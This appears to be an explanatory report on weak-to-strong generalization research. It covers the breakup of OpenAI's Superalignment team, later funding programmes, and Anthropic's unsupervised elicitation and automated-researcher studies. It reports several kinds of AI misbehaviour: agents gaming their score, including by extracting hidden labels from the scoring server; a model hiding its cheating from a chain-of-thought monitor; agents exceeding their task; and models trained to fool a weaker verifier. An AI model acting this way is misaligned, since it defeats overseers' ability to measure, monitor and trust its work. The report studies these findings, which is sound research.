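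Refinement tries to avoid such failures by using the strong model to improve the labels. A common version shows it some of the teacher's answers as examples and has it write new ones, as in the first stage of the mathematics method by Yang and colleagues. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* argues that both plain fine-tuning and refinement leave an error that more data can't remove. The argument goes as follows:

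1. Before fine-tuning, a strong model mixes several ways of answering. Suppose it uses a careless persona 70% of the time and a careful one 30% of the time.
2. Its careful answers are already good, so fine-tuning only needs to change the proportions, here to 100% careful.
3. The weak teacher always uses the careful persona, but gets some facts wrong.
4. Plain fine-tuning passes on both the persona and the wrong facts. More labels from the same teacher contain the same errors.
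5. With refinement, the facts come from the strong model. But it has to infer from the examples which persona to use. If it infers correctly 90% of the time, 10% of the new labels will still be careless, however many it writes.
6. A better method would identify the personas separately, then take the proportions from the teacher and the content from the strong model.

The researchers proved that an idealised version of the last method approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the personas are mathematically distinguishable and that each of the teacher's personas is closest to its counterpart in the strong model. The researchers accept that this may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

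The proof shows that refinement leaves some error, but that error may be small. In one example, the error shrinks exponentially as the teacher's versions of the personas become easier to tell apart.

The researchers tested the idea by having GPT-4o-mini learn a persona from several smaller teacher models. Plain fine-tuning made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly passed on the persona. The third method sorted GPT-4o-mini's own answers into groups and trained it on the group most similar to the teacher's answers. This preserved accuracy and passed on the persona, but in a toy setting that assumed a mixture of just one desirable and one undesirable persona, a cleaner division than most real tasks have.

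### Prompting the strong model instead

Weak-to-strong training may also get too much credit for a good result if a well-chosen prompt would have done as well. The prompting tests by Burns and colleagues and the GSM8K tests by Yang and colleagues both pointed to this problem, but they used models from 2024 or earlier and still depended on a teacher or on someone to choose good examples.

A developer could go further and leave out the teacher, relying on what the strong model already represents as true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 models. Some used prompts, including a method in which the model repeatedly labels its own examples. Others searched the model's internal activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.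 They also tested training the model on an easy task, comparing numbers, in the hope that what it learned would carry over to harder tasks.

They argued that earlier tests had been too easy in three ways, and built datasets to correct this:

- **Distracting features.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, but one of the two, chosen at random, had extra punctuation, an unusual tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. In another test it had to judge whether political statements were accurate.
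- **Unbalanced data.** The model had to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.
- **Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, to see whether the model would be confident only about the mathematics.

No method was reliable on any of the three tests. In the political test, most methods sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining several predictors or adding supervision from the easy task helped only partly.

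Canavan and colleagues' experiments had no weak teacher, so they don't show whether prompting is better or worse than weak-to-strong training. But the researchers' criticism also applies to much of the weak-to-strong research. OpenAI's language datasets were balanced and had definite answers, and the confidence loss relies on whatever the student already favours. If political leaning is more prominent to a model than accuracy, rewarding its confidence could strengthen the wrong judgement.

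### What the failures have in common

Apart from the privacy failures, most of these failures involve systematic errors that the training did too little to correct. These errors came from the teacher in the tests with changed images and changed backgrounds, and from the strong model's own biases in refinement and in the methods without a teacher. Relying less on the teacher therefore helps only if the student is more likely to be right on the question at hand. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* accordingly emphasises checking whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly before trying to improve the supervision.

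The teacher and student also need to make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Dong's group cited, Goel and colleagues compared 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. They attributed the student's gains to knowledge the two models did not share.

Researchers found these failures by comparing the students' answers with the correct ones, since disagreement with the teacher alone would not have revealed them. RAVEN and Liu and colleagues' retraining method can run without correct answers, but the researchers needed them to find out that the methods worked.

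## What became of the work and the funding at OpenAI after the team was dissolved?

In May 2024 OpenAI moved the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. By late August, at least seven of the founding paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI. The company kept studying how people and weaker models can supervise stronger ones, but mostly by methods other than weak-to-strong generalization. Its nonprofit paid at least $4.9 million of the promised $10 million in grants. OpenAI has since funded outside research through a British government programme and a new fellowship. It did not ask for work on weak-to-strong generalization when it announced the fellowship.

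### How the team broke up

The team had lost one of its leaders, Sutskever, before the founding paper came out. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him, but after the staff rebelled he said he deeply regretted his part in it. OpenAI rehired Altman within days. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the team, that Sutskever never returned to work and did not direct the team after late November. OpenAI still named him as a contributor when it announced the Fast Grants on 14 December.

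In April 2024, The Information (2024) reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what either of them had leaked. When Burns and Izmailov presented the paper in February, their host had already introduced Izmailov as a former member of the Superalignment team who now worked on reasoning (models that work through a problem in steps before answering).

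In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released in June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal practice and that he had removed the sensitive parts first. According to him, when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

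He also said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI could not protect its models from theft by foreign actors, and that he sent it to board members after a security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning and later told him that, without it, the leak would have led to a warning instead of his dismissal. Before OpenAI fired him, he said, a lawyer asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company.

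OpenAI did not respond when Transformer, an AI newsletter, asked about this account for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024). The account concerns security and internal politics. Even if it is fully accurate, it gives no reason to think that OpenAI objected to the research on weak-to-strong generalization.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike posted "I resigned" the same day (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. On 17 May, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune's report that day. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

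OpenAI then disbanded the team. *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team'* (PYMNTS, 2024) reports that the company told Bloomberg that spreading the members across its research would help it reach its safety goals. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical approaches to making future models safe. The founding experiment didn't fit neatly into either category, because it was a practical test on existing models of a problem that OpenAI did not expect to face in full until later.

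### The shortage of computing power

Kahn's sources described in more detail how the 2023 computing pledge failed. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and teams could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's attempt to remove Altman, although another said the team had faced it from the beginning. With Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its share. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team completed the weak-to-strong paper.

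Aschenbrenner told Patel that the pledge had helped recruit many of the staff and that OpenAI had decided not to keep it. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev.

That figure alone does not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. The pledge covered four years, and OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the 20% over them. One of Kahn's sources said the pledge could have meant 1 or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. But the team lasted only ten months, so it could not have received any computing power saved for the fourth year.

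### Where the paper's authors went

Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Sutskever and Leike were gone by mid-May. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named three more of the paper's authors among those who had left by late August: Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI had therefore lost both people who had presented the work to the public, one of whom Leike credited with the idea.

Other safety researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He had quit in April, so his estimate probably relied partly on former colleagues. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud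 of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

The breakup split up the group behind the experiment, but Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could continue similar projects.

Several of those who left continued to work on the subject elsewhere. Leike and Kirchner joined Anthropic, where Kirchner later worked on *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Aschenbrenner moved furthest from technical research. Within two months of his dismissal, he published a long essay on the future of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he then used it as the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

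### Related research at OpenAI

Two papers from the summer of 2024 most clearly continued the team's programme. They appeared within about two months after the team was dissolved, so the researchers probably did much of the work while it still existed.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, came out in June with Leike as its last author. The researchers trained a model to point out errors in code, to help the people who rate code for training. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63% of cases. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

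This is scalable oversight, and it matches the first part of Leike's plan to combine such help with weak-to-strong training.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* followed in July, with Kirchner as first author. Its researchers trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check:

1. The small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
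2. The strong model learned to write correct solutions that the small model would accept.
3. It also learned, in a separate role, to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model.
4. The researchers repeated these steps, so that the small model met increasingly deceptive solutions.

The small model became harder to fool, and people checking the solutions under time pressure became more accurate. By contrast, training the strong model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to follow. A weak model supervised a strong one, as in the founding experiment, but here the strong model adapted its work to what the weak one could judge. That may be difficult if the best solution is too complicated for any weak supervisor to follow.

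In 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, whose authors included Bowen Baker and Leo Gao from the founding paper, used GPT-4o as a weak supervisor to read a more capable model's written reasoning and look for signs of cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating this way than when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the suspicious reasoning in training, the stronger model learned to cheat without writing about it, which made the monitoring less effective.

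In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to see the arrival of AGI as a sudden break, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a continuous development. A company that expects gradual progress has less reason to study a very large gap between supervisor and model, because each generation of models could help people supervise the next, much as in bootstrapping.

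OpenAI may have done work on weak-to-strong generalization that it never published. The company opened an informal alignment blog in December 2025. In *Announcing*, the LessWrong post that introduced the blog, a member of the alignment team wrote that they had found more safety research at OpenAI than they expected after joining in January 2025. Much of it had no suitable outlet because it was too short or informal for the main company blog.

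The company's main safety publications in late 2026 concentrate on testing and containing models:

- OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) deals with keeping models in isolated environments during research, watching them closely when staff use them, and blocking misuse by the public.

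Neither has a section on weak-to-strong generalization. Scalable oversight, the other approach OpenAI named when it founded the team, has lasted better as a term. A 2026 OpenAI job advertisement for a researcher in alignment oversight listed it among the desired experience.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist says about generalization

The fullest recent account of how OpenAI thinks about alignment is *An Alien Mind* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. Pachocki calls generalization "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" but does not mention weak-to-strong generalization.

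Pachocki is mainly concerned with whether a model will keep to the values it has learned in situations unlike those in its training. This is a different kind of generalization from the one in the founding experiment, which dealt with a supervisor's mistakes on a fixed type of question. Even a supervisor who labelled every training example correctly would face this problem. It includes the case that worried Leike, in which a model behaves differently because it believes nobody can check its work.

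According to Pachocki, developers now use two main kinds of alignment training. In the first, they use reinforcement learning to reward a model for following written principles, usually with another AI judging its actions. This can work very well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Pachocki cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

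In this kind of training, the judge may be less capable than the model it judges, or may share its blind spots. This also raises the founding experiment's question of how a model generalizes from a judge's mistakes, which Pachocki does not discuss.

The second kind relies on pretraining. Developers can write training data that encourages good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better-behaved parts of what it has already learned from human text. The Superalignment team similarly suggested that a weak teacher only needs to draw out knowledge a strong student already has. Pachocki objects that such good behaviour may not survive further training, because a model under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to suit them. The founding paper did not test for this risk.

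Pachocki writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization" and that we are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. The theorems about weak-to-strong generalization are too narrow to amount to such a theory.

Without such a theory, he says, checking whether alignment methods have worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main way of checking has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

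But he reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it out. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activations, and mentions research on training models to confess what they have done.

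OpenAI still plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, much as the Superalignment team proposed in 2023. Pachocki lists this as part of the company's first priority. The team had proposed weak-to-strong training as one way to align such a researcher, but Pachocki emphasises monitoring, keeping people involved, and slowing development where necessary. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at full speed for much longer. The team's four-year deadline for solving the core technical problem falls in July 2027.

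### What happened to the grants

OpenAI does not appear to have cancelled the grant programme after it dissolved the team in May 2024, since Li and Arora published research on the subject of their grant in March 2025. The nonprofit's tax return gives only annual figures, so it does not show how much of the $4.9 million OpenAI paid before the dissolution and how much afterwards.

It is also unclear what happened to the remaining $5 million or so. OpenAI may have paid it through one of its companies or in a later year, or may have spent less than it advertised.

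Grantees lost many of the people they might have expected to meet at OpenAI's planned office hours. Other staff could have taken over the sessions, but grantees working on weak-to-strong generalization would have had fewer of the original researchers to ask.

OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowships after their first year. It is unclear whether it did so or held a second round of Fast Grants. OpenAI called its next fellowship a new pilot programme, which suggests the company did not see it as a renewal of the old one.

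### Later funding for outside researchers

OpenAI returned to funding alignment research on a similar scale in February 2026, when it gave £5.6 million, about $7.5 million, to the Alignment Project run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Two months later it announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. The three programmes differ considerably:

| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
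|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | December 2023 | July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Total funding | $10 million | £27 million from all partners | Not announced |
| Who selects | OpenAI | AISI, with outside reviewers | OpenAI |
| What recipients get | $100,000 to $2 million, or a $150,000 student fellowship | Project funding, including for staff and computing | Monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor |
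| Call or announcement names weak-to-strong generalization | Yes | No | No |

If Schmidt paid about half of the Fast Grants, OpenAI's own share was around $5 million, less than it has now committed to the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's first backers also included Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes a slower and more elaborate selection process than OpenAI's. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About 7% of the original applicants received funding, compared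 with, if TTIC's figures are right, fewer than 2% for the Fast Grants.

OpenAI became a partner as AISI announced these first awards, so the choice of subjects says little about OpenAI's own priorities. The 60 projects draw on fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI highlights three of them:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
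- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Physicists at Stanford are developing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

The LawZero project comes closest to weak-to-strong generalization, since it also depends on whether one model can reliably check another. The programme also supports learning theory, the field of many academics who tried to explain OpenAI's result. Theorists could therefore apply to it for funding to study weak-to-strong generalization, but they would have to argue for the topic's relevance themselves.

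The Safety Fellowship is less than half as long as the Superalignment Fellowship. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026). It is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from many fields, not only graduate students. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, an AI safety research centre that also answers applicants' questions.

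OpenAI offers these fellows more guidance than it promised in 2023. Each fellow works with OpenAI mentors and must finish a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows receive credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. A fellow therefore still could not repeat the founding experiment with the original GPT-4-family base models unless OpenAI made a special arrangement.

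OpenAI accepted fellowship applications for four weeks and gave itself up to twelve more weeks to reply, compared with the four it had promised Fast Grants applicants. The fellowship's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, serious misuse and "agentic oversight", the supervision of AI systems that act on their own. A proposal on weak supervisors could fit under agentic oversight. The first fellows are due to finish in February 2027.

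## How did the agenda continue at Anthropic, and what happened when AI agents took it over?

Former members of the Superalignment team continued the work at Anthropic with new colleagues. In 2025 they tried having a strong model label its own training data instead of using a weak teacher. In April 2026 they assigned the problem of weak-to-strong generalization to nine AI agents, which raised PGR on a set of chat comparisons from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents also found several ways to cheat, and the one method that Anthropic tried in production training had no measurable effect. By August, Anthropic's researchers were using agents to improve models' scores on public safety benchmarks, without a weak teacher.

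### Training without a teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* whether a strong model that already has the necessary abilities needs a weak supervisor's labels. Burns and Leike were among the paper's fifteen authors. The researchers describe their approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

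Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together in the strong model's own judgement. It scores a set of labelled examples D as follows:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

- P(D) is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results.
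- I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both marked correct.
- α sets the balance between the two. The researchers started with 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Ruling out contradictions leaves one true statement in each pair. The model gives "honesty is more harmless" a higher probability when "writing correct code is more harmless" is labeled true, and vice versa, so labeling both true scores well. Labeling lying and cheating as more harmless would be just as logically consistent. ICM rejects those labels only because the pretrained model has already learned reasonably well what "harmless" means.

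Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
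4. It accepts the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls, it still accepts the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a number that shrinks during the search.

The last rule lets the search escape a poor start, and the algorithm can also return to an example and correct its label. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

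### Results against human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models. The figures below are accuracy on test questions:

| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a mathematics solution is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judge whether an answer repeats a common misconception | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless chat answer | 68.0% | 65.5% |
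| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM beat the human labels on the chat task, where one person had labeled each example. On each of the other datasets, ICM came within about a point of the correct labels. The blog task stands in for superhuman ability because five hired annotators scored only about 60% on it.

The models did worse when the researchers replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. Burns and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023, when their student models coped well with random errors and badly with errors they could simulate. But those students were trained on the labels, while the Llama models received them as examples in a prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels worked better because they matched the model's own understanding of the task.

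They then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chat answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

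This is a striking result for a method that uses no human labels, but the scores are only ratings from a Claude 4 Opus reward model. The researchers also tested the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. Good human labels were therefore still useful in 2025, at least on tasks that people can judge.

### What the method cannot find

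ICM can only bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model. The researchers demonstrated this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked Llama 70B which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. A weak teacher would have helped, since even unreliable labels would have given some information about the right rule.

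*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this failure. It treats ICM, debate and bootstrapping as ways of finding behaviour that the pretrained model considers jointly likely. Its main theorem shows that such methods succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well, and for the sun poems the approximation was very poor.

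The more worrying case is a model that settles on the wrong concept and applies it consistently. Canavan and colleagues later found examples in which methods without a teacher sorted political statements by their leaning instead of their accuracy. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

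### Nine agents on OpenAI's problem

Leike and Kirchner returned to weak teachers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The study also tested the Superalignment team's larger plan to hand alignment research over to AI. The researchers chose weak-to-strong generalization because PGR gives an agent a single number to improve.

They used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents could train models, post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. The human researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and set no limit on submissions.

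The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Their task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. OpenAI's methods had done worst on this task, called reward modelling, though with different data and models. Half of the test came from the same collections as the training data, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and half from two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

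Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on its confident labels
- unsupervised elicitation
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher

Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

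The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents started with those tuned versions and could also invent new methods. If the people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The rules were also broader than OpenAI's, because a method could use the strong model's abilities in any way, "with or without leveraging generalization". A PGR of 0.97 therefore does not mean that the small teacher's labels contained nearly enough information to train the student.

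Humans also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on the same few approaches, mainly self-training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that these agents' final PGR was almost three times the human result, which would be a little under 0.7. More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. This happened when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it, and when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

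### What the agents came up with

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the methods, none of them with the top score of 0.97:

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a direction in the student's internal activations that seems to separate true from false, uses it to weight the teacher's labels, then adjusts the student by trial and error until its answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the options | 0.93 |
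| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects it | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trusts labels less if the student cannot learn them easily | 0.62 |

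Most of these combine known techniques. CCS, for example, comes from a 2022 paper that Burns wrote with other colleagues.

The MDL curriculum closely resembles one of the human baselines, which trains only on confident labels, yet it scored three times as high as the best of those baselines. Its extra stage of training may explain some of the difference. But such a large gap between similar methods suggests that careful tuning, or choosing the best of many attempts, also contributed a lot to the agents' scores.

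The EM posterior deserves a closer look, because Anthropic later tried it on a production model. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard way of estimating something hidden by alternating between guessing it and refitting a model to the guesses. Here the hidden quantity is which of two chat answers, A or B, is really better. The method has six steps:

1. Ask the untrained student to choose between A and B, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. With three wordings this gives six results. Each is a margin, the log-probability of A minus that of B.
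2. Turn the margins into a starting probability that A is better.
3. Record four facts about each example: how confident the teacher is, the student's average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether student and teacher agree.
4. Estimate from these facts how often the teacher picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. The method has no correct labels, so it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most likely.
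5. Combine the starting probability with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, and make the result sharper for clear cases and softer for doubtful ones.
6. Train the student on these corrected labels. Then use its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the student starts with a probability of 0.7 that A is better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The corrected probability for A is:

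(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method still favours A because the teacher is only slightly better than chance here. If the teacher picked B 90% of the time when B was better and 10% of the time when A was better, the probability that A is better would fall to 0.21, and the method would favour the teacher's choice, B.

Unlike OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss, the EM posterior sets the balance between student and teacher separately for each example. But without correct labels, both methods can identify the teacher's mistakes only if the student's predictions are informative.

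### An academic name for a different method

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, by Shin, Cooper and Sala, proposed a measure called "overlap density", the share of examples with both an easy and a hard pattern. The agents' "overlap density" has the same name, yet Wen, Qiu and colleagues give it as an example of an "alien" idea, one that people might not have considered.

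| | Shin, Cooper and Sala | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find examples that contain both patterns | Find examples whose weak labels fit the student's representation |
| Teacher's confidence | Treats the least confident examples as containing only the hard pattern | Prefers examples on which the teacher is moderately confident, at about 89% |
| Similarity | Compares all other examples with that hard group | Checks whether similar examples have the same weak label, and how many similar examples there are |
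| Other signals | None | Checks whether a simple classifier can predict the weak label from the student's representation |
| Use | Choose between sources of data | Keep the top half of one dataset |

Both methods select data using the teacher's confidence and the similarity between examples, but the agents' version doesn't separate easy patterns from hard ones. It could give a high score to an example with only an easy pattern if the teacher labelled that example and its neighbours consistently. Shin, Cooper and Sala's method is designed to avoid such examples. The agents' check on neighbouring labels is closer to Lang and colleagues' theory, in which similar examples should have the same answer. The agents may have picked up the term from Shin, Cooper and Sala's 2024 paper, but they did not reproduce its method.

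### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervising a strong model:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It skipped the teacher and had the student choose that answer.
- On coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped solutions by which AI model had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others.
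- Some trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next.
- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone, and checked whether PGR rose. To save effort, they did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten in several hundred hours of work. With looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Anthropic wrote that it had detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The researchers also kept mathematics and coding out of the main search and used them only to test finished methods, because those tasks were too easy to exploit.

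Disqualification deals with the obvious cheating, but a milder problem affects all the agents' scores. The agents could submit as often as they liked and see the result each time, so the best score is partly due to luck. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. They recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

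### Did the methods transfer?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings such as learning rates but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this second method relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much poorer for code.

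The mathematics result is the strongest evidence that the agents had found a real improvement, because the best method was developed on a different kind of task and performed almost as well on mathematics. However, the test used the same two small models.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data showing which chat answers people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

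Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the best method had failed. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. Their account is more reliable because they ran the experiment and describe in detail what went wrong. Anthropic has therefore reported no production test of the method that reached 0.97.

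The failure makes sense given how the EM posterior works. Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the answers in the production data, so its starting probabilities were close to 0.5. That gives the method little to weigh against the teacher's labels, so the result is close to plain fine-tuning. The researchers had asked the model for a one-letter choice, and they think its preferences might have been clearer if it had reasoned first. They tried only this one approach, so the agents' ideas might still help large models, though nothing so far shows that they do.

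### Outside reactions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues released their code, data and baselines, but no outside group appears to have published a replication. The most relevant outside criticism concerns what such results can prove about automated alignment research in general.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues published that criticism a month later in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They don't dispute the April result, and they cite it as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents improve a score and people still make the difficult judgements, such as what the score means for safety.

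They worry about what happens when agents take over those judgements too. Alignment research ultimately produces an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. Nobody can check this estimate directly without deploying the model and risking serious harm. If people approve the wrong arguments, agents trained on their approval will learn to make convincing mistakes, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

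Bowkis and colleagues add that evidence can mislead even when each piece is sound. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model. The chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but could be nearly 10% if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

The two remedies they consider most promising are generalization and scalable oversight, the same two that OpenAI named when it founded the Superalignment team. Anthropic similarly suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on such tasks nobody can measure whether the training has generalized well, so researchers would have to predict it. The April experiment does not help much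 with this, because the agents received a score based on correct answers after every attempt.

### From weak teachers to public benchmarks

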